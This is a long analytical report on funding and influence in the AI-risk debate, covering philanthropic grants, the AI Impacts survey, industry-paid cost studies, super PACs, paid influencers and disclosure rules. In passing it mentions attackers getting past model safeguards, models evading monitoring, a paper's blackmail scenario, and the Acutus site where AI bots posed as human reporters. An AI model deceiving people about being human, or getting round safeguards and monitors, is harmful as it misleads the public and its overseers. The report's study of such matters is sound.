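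A commenter who was about to start work at Open Philanthropy examined its grants. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Cremer worked, had received them steadily. Kemp's institution, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, did not appear in the grants database, so there was no grant to withdraw. The commenter had looked for a proven case of retaliation for years and had not found one. This is fair but inconclusive evidence against a policy of punishing critics, because it is impossible to tell from grants made before a paper came out how a funder would treat its authors afterwards, and nobody outside knows why the Cambridge centre had no grant.

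Cremer largely agreed about Open Philanthropy. She had asked the senior scholars for their evidence and found it unconvincing, and her own dealings with the funder's staff suggested the opposite. But the scholars had influence over junior researchers' money and jobs, and they had acted on their belief. She asked how to prevent that if the funder itself was behaving well.

She asks about the most plausible form of the chilling effect. Suppose a critical paper needs the support of its author, a senior colleague and a director, and each independently has a 20% chance of giving up on it out of fear. Only about 51% of such papers (0.8³) will appear, even if the funder would have welcomed every one.

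Some reviewers may also have been hostile because they just thought the paper was bad. One commenter under Cremer's post said the paper tried to cover too much and often asserted things without arguing for them. The commenter thought a field has terrible standards if people lose funding for criticising its dominant view, but that losing funding for poor criticism is quite reasonable. The commenter admitted that this distinction is difficult to apply, because funders who hold the dominant view have to decide whether a criticism of it is poor. Cremer kept the reviewers anonymous to protect them, so no outsider can check whether they objected to the paper's quality or to what it criticised.

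In January 2023, about ten members of the movement anonymously published a long critique. They accepted that funders were sincere about welcoming disagreement, but withheld their names because grantmakers seemed to have similar backgrounds and opinions, and because the critics had seen which projects got money.

### What the largest funder says it supports

In *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024), Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy handled AI governance and policy, tried to correct misconceptions about its grants. He said it had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with fundamental premises of its work on catastrophic risks, including some who doubted that AI posed such risks at all. He added that its grantees often disagreed with one another and sometimes campaigned for nearly opposite policies. He also said that Open Philanthropy turned down most funding opportunities it saw,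 for many reasons, and that most guesses he had heard about those reasons were wrong.

Some cases fit his account. It funded the payments to the eleven sceptics in the 2023 collaboration. David Thorstad, who asked for outside judges in its essay contest, had done consulting work for it. He had also reviewed Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI and given a much lower probability of catastrophe than Carlsmith did. At the time he worked for the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, which was closely associated with longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. He used his blog to attack much of the case for longtermism. *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David* (2025) praises the institute for employing him, but complains that there is little point in asking for serious criticism if people then mostly ignore it.

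Muehlhauser's post left out one restriction. A reader called Jason noticed that Muehlhauser had described recommending right-of-centre policy groups to "several funders" without saying whether Good Ventures was one of them. Five days later Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI. He said that the boundaries were fuzzy and that other donors had millions available for such work. This restriction concerns politics, not doubts about AI risk, but if readers have to question a funder to learn what it won't support, cautious applicants will probably assume it has other limits.

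In the same discussion Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, guessed that publicly criticising Good Ventures or Moskovitz could greatly affect someone's chances of getting Good Ventures money. He thought criticism of Open Philanthropy mattered much less. His own later experience is some evidence against the first guess. In 2026 he announced a new grant programme, Lightcone Commons, whose first donors included Moskovitz, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. But Habryka was already well known and had other backers, including the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, so Moskovitz's tolerance of his criticism may not reassure a doctoral student.

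### Counting criticism that nobody published

It is hard to tell whether dependence on philanthropic funding deters criticism, because papers that were never written leave no record. Grant databases list successful applications, but they don't show which ones were toned down first or which were never submitted. A shortage of sceptical papers could mean that researchers are afraid to write them, or that few sceptics think the subject is worth a career. Even a well-documented rejection proves little, since funders reject most applicants.

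Anonymous surveys could better estimate how many critics withhold criticism because of a funder. In a list experiment, half the respondents would see four harmless statements, such as "I missed a deadline last year", and report only how many were true of them. The other half would see the same four and a fifth, "I withheld a criticism last year because of a funder". If the averages were 2.1 and 2.4, about 30% of respondents had withheld a criticism, and none would have had to admit it individually. But with 200 people in each half and a standard deviation of one statement, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way. Repeating the survey with academics who don't need the grants would show whether dependence made a difference.

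Funders could also publish renewal rates. If they renewed 60% of grants to their critics and 80% of grants to other grantees, a study would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. A gap could reflect the quality of the work, so someone who did not know which grantees had been critical would need to rate it. Equal rates would ease concerns about retaliation, but would provide no information about people who had kept quiet.

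Another test is whether grantees criticise a funder more after it leaves their area. Good Ventures had stopped supporting some organisations by late 2024. If their staff then became noticeably more critical of Good Ventures, it could be because they had been cautious while it funded them, or because they were angry at losing the money.

### The charge of manufactured alarm

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, has mapped hundreds of groups that work on existential risk from AI. She traces much of their money to a few donors connected with effective altruism, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Weiss-Blatt puts their total spending at more than $1 billion and calls the result an inflated ecosystem built from the top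 down.

In November 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, used her research to denounce a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He argued that its "propaganda money" had turned Americans against AI. As evidence, he cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

Weiss-Blatt's mapping supports the limited conclusion that readers will overestimate how widely people share the concern if they count a hundred organisations that rely on the same donor as a hundred independent opinions. Coefficient says much the same about the field's origins when it takes credit in the 2025 letter for having "jumpstarted" AI safety from 2015.

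The $1 billion figure is not enough to support Sacks's conclusion, because it covers all spending to study or reduce the risk, not just publicity. In 2025, for example, Coefficient gave $157 million to technical safety research. Research can still influence opinion, as the literature on the funding effect shows, and some donors on this side also pay video creators and political groups. But a measure of spending on persuasion would have to separate those payments from the salaries of people who test software.

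The poll doesn't establish Sacks's claim either. China and the United States differ in press freedom, recent economic growth and much else that could affect how people see a new technology. Evidence for his claim would have to show that American opinion worsened as the money arrived, and worsened most among people the donors' messages reached.

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the public mostly fears cheating, bias and job losses, not the extinction scenarios that worry the billionaires. If he is right, either the donors failed to persuade the public or they were never the main cause of its distrust. He gave no figures, but a pollster could check by asking people what worries them, in their own words. Adelstein also said a risk is no less serious because some rich people believe in it. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied that AI had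 enormous potential as well as unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view.

Sacks himself came to the White House from venture capital and has long argued for leaving AI largely unregulated. His background does not refute his argument, nor does Moskovitz's money refute the case for worrying about AI.

### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts, a research group whose backers include Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, released the results of a survey of AI researchers in January 2024. Half of those who answered gave at least a 5% probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported complaints that the group's funding and the framing of the questions had biased the results towards alarm.

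Katja Grace, who led the survey, answered that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to wipe out humanity, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people assumed. Neither her funding nor her essay is evidence of whether the 5% figure is sound, but anyone can examine how she got it.

AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. This matters if the aim is to represent everyone who studies AI's effects, but less if the aim is to learn what the people who build these systems think. AI Impacts had added more venues since its earlier surveys.

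The response rate is a bigger problem. About 20,000 researchers received invitations and 2,778, or 14%, answered. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took a "doomer" perspective. If other sceptics did the same, the survey overstated concern. If 695 of the people who didn't answer (4%) had declined for that reason and would have put the risk below 5%, including them would cut the share of researchers who put it at 5% or above from 50% to 40%. Including 2,778 such people (16% of those who didn't answer) would cut it to 25%. Mitchell suggested that busy senior people were also less likely to reply, but it isn't clear how that would affect the result.

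The wording of the questions clearly matters. According to Scientific American, respondents to some questions had to assume that someone would eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task. A researcher who gives that a 50% chance and answers 5% to such a question believes the overall risk from such machines is 2.5%. More strikingly, the survey's respondents collectively gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but gave even odds that machines could fully automate every occupation only by 2116. The two questions are similar enough that the 69-year gap suggests many respondents had no settled view, and the same may be true of their answers about extinction.

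Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who took part in the survey and later regretted it, complained that nobody had specified how AI might cause extinction. That makes the answers harder to interpret, though a question that named one mechanism would have missed all the others. Grace argued that at least one survey should ask whether researchers take the risk seriously. Many headlines were worse than the questions because they reported a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity and left out disempowerment, which the question also covered. The survey also found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, a reassuring result that got less attention.

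These faults would be just as serious if an AI company had paid for the survey. They make 5% a poor estimate of the danger, and Dietterich doubts that most respondents analysed the risk carefully. The finding that many AI researchers do not dismiss the risk is much more reliable, since it would hold even if thousands of sceptics had refused to answer. AI Impacts could reduce the remaining doubt by choosing 200 non-respondents at random and following up, with payment if necessary, until nearly all had answered a single question about extinction. That would measure non-respondents' views to within about seven percentage points. To address the complaint about framing, it could let Dietterich write a second version of the question and assign the two versions at random.

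## Industry money against claims of AI risk

Companies and investors that expect to lose from strict AI laws also pay people to argue against those laws. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races during the 2026 US midterm elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on election advertising. Part of that money came from a rival network that wants stronger AI laws.

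The industry seems to have spent little of its money on counter-research. Few commissioned studies have appeared in the debates over state AI laws, and the clearest examples dispute a law's cost rather than the danger it addresses.

### Studies of what a law would cost

The best-documented study concerns SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the most expensive AI models take precautions against mass casualties and enormous economic damage. In *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), the consultancy Encina Advisors concluded that substantial parts of California's AI industry would close or leave the state if the bill passed.

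The study names no sponsor. The sponsor was probably the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), which led a business coalition against the bill, or its research affiliate, the California Foundation for Commerce and Education, which hosts the study on its website. The foundation promises impartial research and also aims to teach the public the virtues of private enterprise.

Encina collected published figures on the size of California's AI industry. The state had 32 of the 50 AI companies that Forbes considered most promising, for example, and startups in the San Francisco Bay Area had raised $27.4 billion in 2023. Encina did not survey companies about their plans, model their decisions or compare the bill with an earlier law. Its figures therefore show how much California could lose if the industry left, but not how likely that was. Encina said the loss was difficult to quantify. Its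 claims that one of the bill's thresholds was unclear and another arbitrary relied on an interview published by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

Some of Encina's numbers are wrong or misleading. It wrote that the state's capital gains taxes had risen by 32%, from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion, but the rise was 132%. It also attributed 111,259 jobs and $1.86 billion in income tax to an "AI-related industry". The official category covers research in the physical, engineering and life sciences, apart from biotechnology and nanotechnology, whether or not it involves AI. The mislabelling helps the case against the bill, but the percentage error looks like carelessness because it understates the growth that Encina wanted to emphasise.

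Encina never disputed that AI could cause a catastrophe. It cited research in which attackers got past the safeguards of several leading models, and argued that developers might therefore be unable to affirm that their models posed no unreasonable risk. Supporters of the bill could have cited the same research in favor of passing it.

Nine days later, in *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024), CalChamber repeated Encina's conclusion and the 32% mistake. It called the study "a recent analysis" and did not say who had paid for it. The following year, in *Report Concludes AB 566 Threatens California’s Economy, Consumers, Small Businesses* (2025), it disclosed that it had commissioned a study of a privacy bill, so it has no general policy against disclosing such funding.

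A California Assembly committee provided the closest thing to an independent check. It concluded that the bill would not create exorbitant costs for startups that wanted to train large models. However, the committee was analyzing an earlier version of the bill, and it was hardly neutral, since it described the bill's requirements as the bare minimum Californians should expect. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so there is no way to know whether the companies would have left.

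Later business studies estimated what AI laws would cost. Encina's *Economic and Competitiveness Impacts of 2025 Priority Bills* (2025) estimated that a California bill on automated decisions about employees would cost businesses at least $523.7 million a year in extra personnel costs, even if only a small share of workers appealed against decisions or asked for their data. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, forecast the loss of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in output by 2030 if every state copied Colorado's law against discrimination by AI.

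That forecast depends on a projection from the Common Sense Institute, a think tank, that the law would reduce productivity in Colorado by 1%. The Chamber's other estimate, which assumed only that small businesses would invest less in AI, was 92,000 jobs. The two organisations' results also differ in how much output is lost per job. The institute expected Colorado to lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output, or $175,000 per job. The Chamber's national figures work out at about $75,000 per job, and Crenshaw and Richards do not explain the difference.

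Trade associations have attacked the risk claims more directly, but as open advocates. In April 2024 Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, wrote to California's legislators that SB 1047 would force developers to engage in "speculative fiction" (Chamber of Progress, 2024). After the bill passed, the group's press release *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* compared it to *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator*. Calling a scenario fiction is not evidence against it, but the group also argued that the state should regulate people who misuse AI instead of the companies that develop it, and readers can assess that argument for themselves. Because the group used its own name, they can also see whose interests it represents.

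### Leading the Future and Build American AI

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 to campaign for light regulation and a single national set of rules that would override state laws. It and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, gave at least as much.

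OpenAI says that Brockman and his wife donated in a personal capacity, and that the company neither funds nor directs the network. Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, doubts this. It points out that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, helped to set up the network, though he says he has no part in its daily decisions. It also reports that the director of the network's non-profit arm called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a journalist. OpenAI continued to deny funding the network.

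Much of the network's advertising does not discuss AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes a $372,000 advertising campaign for Republican candidate Chris Gober that called him a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to defeat China. The advertisements did not address whether AI is dangerous or tell voters that AI was the reason for the campaign.

The non-profit arm, Build American AI, campaigns on the issue itself and does not have to name its donors. It planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising in its first few months, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). The heads of Leading the Future said they would "expose and challenge the misinformation" that ideological groups were spreading.

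In 2026 a marketing agency working for Build American AI invited the journalist Taylor Lorenz to join one of its campaigns, and she reported the offer in WIRED. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, reproduced parts of her article in *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026). Agencies offered creators deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's progress in AI as a threat. In the sample lines, a parent worries that China will take their children's data and American jobs.

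Lorenz also found two parenting influencers, one with 412,000 Instagram followers, who had made videos for Build American AI about the importance of developing AI in the United States. Both labelled the posts as advertisements but did not name the advertiser. Viewers therefore knew that someone had paid, but could not tell that the advertiser was part of a network funded by AI investors. The Tech Oversight Project's term for such posts, "undisclosed influencer ads", overstates the problem. The sample lines raised a different fear rather than answering any claim about AI risk.

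Build American AI also claimed more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* calculated from Google and Meta data that the group spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements asking people to sign up, or about a dollar per name. Many of those people may sincerely agree with the group, but the size of such a list mostly reflects the advertising budget. Neither Build American AI nor Leading the Future addressed Transformer's questions about the campaign.

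### A reporter who did not exist

In April 2026, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, received an interview request from a "Michael Chen" at a news site called Acutus. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, a watchdog that monitors AI companies, concluded in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that Chen was almost certainly software.

He ran the site's 94 articles through an AI detector, which classified 69% as entirely AI-written, 28% as partly AI-written, and three articles as human-written. Detectors make mistakes, but the site's public code supported the finding. The code included a button for generating a draft and a field for suggesting questions to an "AI interviewer". Public records of the editing process showed that someone typically resolved all flagged problems within 44 seconds, and that the site had published 42 articles its own automated reviewer had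 marked as needing revision.

About 15% of the articles were about AI, and these tended to attack people who wanted to regulate it. In one, Acutus said it had contacted the business clients of John Sherman, an AI safety campaigner, to ask whether they would continue to work with him. Fear of having their clients contacted gives critics a more concrete reason to keep quiet than uncertainty about what a foundation will think.

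Johnston inferred who was behind the site. The president of Novus, a public relations firm, had shared the site's articles and appeared in one as a source. Novus listed the consultancy Targeted Victory as a client, and Targeted Victory's chief executive had co-founded Leading the Future. Landymore fairly described the links to OpenAI as circumstantial in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*.

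Leading the Future replied that it had not known about Acutus until it saw the article. It said that an outside vendor appeared to have used the site, and that it had stopped working with the vendor. The reply supports Johnston's suspicion that someone working for the network had used Acutus. It does not show that Leading the Future asked for this or that OpenAI paid for it.

Obsolete reports that Lorenz and Johnston later connected Build American AI to two accounts on X that posed as opponents. One was called "Doomers are dumb". The other, "John Doomer", posted violent messages in the voice of someone terrified of AI. If the connection is right, someone on the industry's side was writing a bad version of the argument they wanted to discredit. This is worse than playing devil's advocate, because the audience doesn't know the opponent is fake.

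Readers asked about The Midas Project's funding too. One praised the investigation but said the publication should explain who wrote it and who funded it.

### Paid warnings

The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Its non-profit, Public First Action, had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that half came from Anthropic. When Anthropic announced its first $20 million in February, it said that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposed to regulation, according to WYSU (2026).

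Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the network from spending the company's gifts on elections. This restriction has less effect than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for a group's educational work, the group can save its other donors' money for campaigns.

Some of those donors are unknown. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million from unnamed people to super PACs, which must name anyone who gives to them directly. The group declined to comment on its donors. Its leader, Brad Carson, later told CNBC that the group's donors included employees of OpenAI and Google (*What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections*, 2026).

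Leading the Future named the donors to its super PACs, so it was more transparent on this point than the network that demands transparency from AI companies. But Leading the Future has also hidden information. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), it routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

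People worried about AI also pay online creators. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes the Frame Fellowship, which supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks on the condition that 60% of their output was about AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has funded 30 media projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month, enough to buy 20 TikTok videos at the rate Build American AI's agencies offered.

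Both sides pay creators because creators have audiences and campaign groups mostly don't. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million.

The fellowship's 60% rule sets the subject but not the conclusion, and a video about automation at work would count towards it. That leaves a creator more freedom than sample lines from the sponsor do. Hank Green, whose science channel ran an episode sponsored by ControlAI, said he leaned towards thinking it silly that AI would kill everyone. But funders can still choose creators who already agree with them, as the drug companies did with cardiologists. Alarming videos also attract more viewers, whoever pays for them. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, said at the fellowship's closing event that one of his had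 flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in its title with "murder", another detail from the same Anthropic paper. It then got 10 million views.

### Manufactured doubt or manufactured fear

Critics of the AI industry have two opposed explanations of its strategy. One is that it is copying the tobacco industry, whose executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to ask for more evidence of harm rather than dispute it directly. The other comes from AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decisions. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that AI executives talk up remote catastrophes to distract politicians from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes.

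The theories make different predictions, especially about laws against catastrophe.

| | If the industry is copying tobacco | If it gains from distant fears | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statements about catastrophe | Companies cast doubt on it | Companies emphasise it | The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a warning in 2023, while trade groups ridiculed such fears |
| Research | Companies fund studies that question the danger | Companies fund work that stresses it | The business studies above ignore the danger and count the cost of laws |
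| Laws against catastrophe | Companies oppose them | Companies accept them, because they displace other laws | Trade groups fought SB 1047, while Anthropic backed a milder successor |
| Laws against present harms | Companies oppose them | Companies oppose them | Business groups published high cost estimates for laws on employment decisions and discrimination |
| Attacks on people who warn of catastrophe | Common | Rare | Common |

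The tobacco comparison fits the methods of Leading the Future's network better than its messages. The unnamed donors, fake reporter and bought "grassroots" support resemble the cigarette makers' tactics. But the cigarette makers also paid for a large body of scientific research, much of it sound, and nothing comparable has appeared in the fights over state AI laws. In its videos, Build American AI changes the subject to China instead of disputing the evidence. Kayser-Bril points out that Meta and YouTube have used the tobacco industry's argument elsewhere, when their experts testified that the evidence of social media addiction was too weak.

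The tobacco companies also presented a united front, whereas the AI industry is divided. An AI company is the largest known donor to the campaign for more safeguards.

Some evidence supports Kayser-Bril's theory. He notes that official documents from the United States in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the executives' warning about extinction and praised voluntary rules that the companies had designed. She later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. None of the executives who had called for a moratorium in March 2023 observed one.

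This sequence doesn't show that the warnings were a diversion. AI improved greatly between 2021 and 2023, which would have changed politicians' concerns even if every executive had kept quiet. The industry's opposition to SB 1047 also counts against the theory. If fear of catastrophe protected companies from other rules, they should have welcomed a bill that dealt only with catastrophe, or at least left it alone. Leading the Future later spent more than $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, a safety law for the most advanced models. According to the newsletter Nonzero, Build American AI's director, Nathan Leamer, seems to regard portraying influential AI critics negatively as part of his job.

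A narrower version of the theory could still apply to Anthropic, which warns about catastrophe and pays people who want to regulate it. Opponents say that such rules would favour Anthropic over its rivals. Its support for SB 53, California's 2025 successor to SB 1047, is only weak evidence of sincerity, because complying would cost it little. Amendments had reduced the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a committee analysis for the California Assembly, and Anthropic was worth about $380 billion in early 2026. Support for a law that would noticeably slow its work would be stronger evidence.

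Neither theory works for the industry as a whole, because the companies have different interests. Even Leading the Future does not oppose every rule. Ryan Cooper of The American Prospect quotes a campaigner who thinks the network's real goal is to avoid all regulation, because it claims to support a national framework but opposes every particular proposal. But the network supported the final version of the RAISE Act after New York's governor had weakened it, and opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for the stronger version. A business that wants rules that cost little to comply with behaves this way, and it can do so without a settled view on whether AI is dangerous.

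### Is industry money a fair counterweight?

David Sacks's complaint about $1 billion of "doomer" philanthropy suggests a defence of the industry's spending. If rich donors pay people to warn about AI, the industry may reasonably pay people to answer them. The other side makes the same argument. Anthropic cited its opponents' resources, and Michael Cohen, then the largest individual donor the Public First network had named, told Transformer he wanted to counteract as much of the industry's political spending as he could.

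Companies have as much right to campaign as philanthropists do. But the advocates model gives no reason to think that spending on both sides will inform anyone unless the money pays for a search for evidence, a capable judge sees the results, neither side can fake them, and the two sides have similar budgets.

The two networks' budgets are closer than either network suggests. Leading the Future had raised less than twice as much as Public First Action by mid-2026, and Public First outspent it in the New York primary, where it spent about $15 million to support Bores. The total resources behind each side are much harder to compare. People whose main concern is civil rights have no sponsor of this size. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that promotes fairness in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the money had polarised the field and drawn attention away from AI's effects on civil rights.

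Industry money contributes less to the evidence on AI risk than philanthropic money does. Much of the philanthropic $1 billion went to research, which other people can check and sometimes refute. An advertisement about China cannot refute a finding about whether a model evades monitoring. Philanthropists' spending on videos and elections has the same weakness, and Leading the Future balances only this part of their money. The network could have used what it spent against Bores to fund 36 essay contests as large as Open Philanthropy's, with every prize going to the best arguments against worrying about AI.

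Voters also had little chance to judge the argument. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show what New Yorkers thought about it. Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Spending on a candidate who is almost certain to win may earn goodwill but is unlikely to change anyone's mind about AI. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

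Acutus fails the condition about faking, because an operator with a language model can produce a reporter, an interview and an article within minutes. Readers who know this have reason to distrust even honest articles that favour the industry.

AI companies could provide a much better counterweight, because they hold evidence that no philanthropist can buy. Ramez Naam's argument that forecasters overestimate AI's performance in real work relied on figures from inside OpenAI and Google. A company that believes outsiders exaggerate the danger could release more such data, including unfavourable results, and let critics on both sides analyse it. Business groups could improve their studies just as easily. CalChamber's side could have asked those 32 promising companies whether they would leave California, published the questions and all the answers, and let the bill's supporters choose someone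 to check the answers.

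## Disclosure rules and what disclosure achieves

Encina Advisors broke no disclosure rule when it left its sponsor's name out of its study of SB 1047. In the United States, how much paid critics must disclose depends mostly on where their criticism appears. Courts require the most disclosure, and the websites where people usually argue about AI risk require none.

### The rules by venue

| Where the criticism appears | Who must disclose | What they must disclose | Who enforces it |
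|---|---|---|---|
| Medical journal | Every author | All support for the paper, plus related payments, shares and positions over three years | The editor, who can refuse, correct or retract the paper |
| NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference | Authors of accepted papers | Funding for the work and related financial interests over three years | The organisers, who mostly rely on authors' word |
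| arXiv, a free server for papers | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody |
| Think tank report | Whoever the think tank's own policy covers | Whatever that policy requires | The think tank |
| Blog or forum | Nobody, unless the post promotes a product | Nothing | Readers who ask |
| Paid social media post that endorses a product | The creator and the advertiser | Any connection to the seller that viewers would not expect | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |
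| Super PAC advertisement | The committee | Donors of more than $200 a year | The Federal Election Commission |
| Non-profit's issue campaign | Usually nobody | Donors can stay anonymous | Nobody |
| Testimony to a House committee | Witnesses from outside government | Related US government grants and contracts, foreign government money, and positions in interested organisations | The committee |
| Expert evidence in a federal civil case | The expert, through the side that hired them | Pay, the basis for every opinion, ten years of publications and four years of testimony | The judge, who can exclude the evidence |

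Most medical journals use a disclosure form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. Some editors also restrict the terms of funding. In *How Does PLoS Medicine Manage Competing Interests?* (2005), the journal's editors explained that they refuse studies whose sponsor controls the decision to publish. This rule goes further than disclosure, which can warn readers about a sponsor's veto but cannot recover results the sponsor withheld.

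Editors rarely investigate what authors declare. In medicine, outsiders can check some declarations because US law requires drug and device companies to report their payments to doctors, and the government publishes the reports in a searchable database. AI companies don't have to report their payments to researchers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call the disclosure norms in technology research lenient. In the later study of social media papers, most of those with company ties disclosed none of them.

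NeurIPS authors add their funding statement only to the final version of a paper, because it could reveal their identity during anonymous review. Readers therefore see funding information that the reviewers did not have. On arXiv, where many AI papers appear first, authors do not have to mention funding. But the server keeps every version of a paper, so anyone can later check whether an earlier version lacked a funding acknowledgement.

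US think tanks that are charities must report their large donors to the IRS, but they can usually remove the names from the public copy of the return. Private foundations must list their grants publicly, so a reader can sometimes find a think tank's sponsor in the sponsor's own tax return, a year or more after the report came out.

The FTC designed its paid-endorsement rules for product advertising. A viewer who sees the word "ad" on a video about shampoo can tell who paid, because the shampoo is in the video. The same label on Build American AI's videos did not identify the sponsor. The FTC's powers are also limited to commerce, so it probably could not act against an undisclosed payment for an opinion about an AI law.

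Election law requires more names to be disclosed, but voters may not learn much from them. Transformer reports that Perplexity, an AI company barred from spending on elections because it is a government contractor, gave Leading the Future $100,000 through a separate entity called Perplex AI. Enforcement is also uncertain, because the Federal Election Commission needs four votes to act and no more than three of its six members may belong to one party. Since 2020, campaigning non-profits such as Public First Action have not had to name their donors, even to the tax authority.

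The House of Representatives wrote its disclosure rule for witnesses mainly to cover government money. A critic can often testify without mentioning a one-off contract from an AI company or a grant from a foundation concerned about AI. The Senate has no equivalent rule that applies to all its committees.

Expert witnesses have much less room to keep quiet about their pay. Opposing lawyers have a reason to bring it up in front of the jury, and can question experts under oath about their pay and past work. Lawyers also generally may not pay experts a fee that depends on the result. These rules do not make experts neutral. In the experiment with forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, experts leaned towards the side they believed had hired them.

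### Standards for AI evaluators

Evaluators have begun to write their own standards. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, published the AEF-1 standard, which sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and transparency. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, follows its own expanded version of AEF-1 in every assessment, including pre-release assessments.

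Governments have written guidance too. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default and publish enough for others to judge a test's limits and, where feasible, repeat the test. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of nine countries and the European Union, published its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* for outside evaluators. Both are voluntary, so an evaluator that ignores them risks its reputation and perhaps some contracts, but not a fine.

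The research institute RAND provided a good model of a disclosure statement the same month in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which ranked ways to protect AI systems from attack. Three of the twelve authors worked for Irregular, which sells security tests and audits to AI companies and governments, and two of those three had founded it and owned shares. A fourth author had co-founded Watertight AI, a startup that makes tools for monitoring AI agents.

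Gekker and colleagues disclosed more than many authors would have. They identified the recommendations that could expand each firm's market, such as new standards for auditing AI companies. They also disclosed that Irregular's staff had helped design the interviews and the workshop behind the rankings. RAND gave the statement to reviewers with no financial stake in the recommendations, and asked them whether the method could have favoured the authors with conflicts of interest and whether the evidence supported the recommendations.

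The statement gives no value for the founders' shares and does not mention Palo Alto Networks, a large security company that employs another author. But a reader can still see at once who would profit from any recommendation about audits.

### FrontierMath

A contract can also require an evaluator to keep quiet, as Epoch AI's did when OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. Epoch AI announced this set of very hard mathematics problems in November 2024 as a test of what AI could do. More than 60 mathematicians contributed. To keep the answers from leaking, Epoch AI had them sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to discuss the problems by email.

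On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved 25.2% of the problems in the FrontierMath benchmark. The best earlier score was 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The first four versions of the FrontierMath paper had not mentioned OpenAI, but the fifth, released the same day as the announcement, thanked the company for its support.

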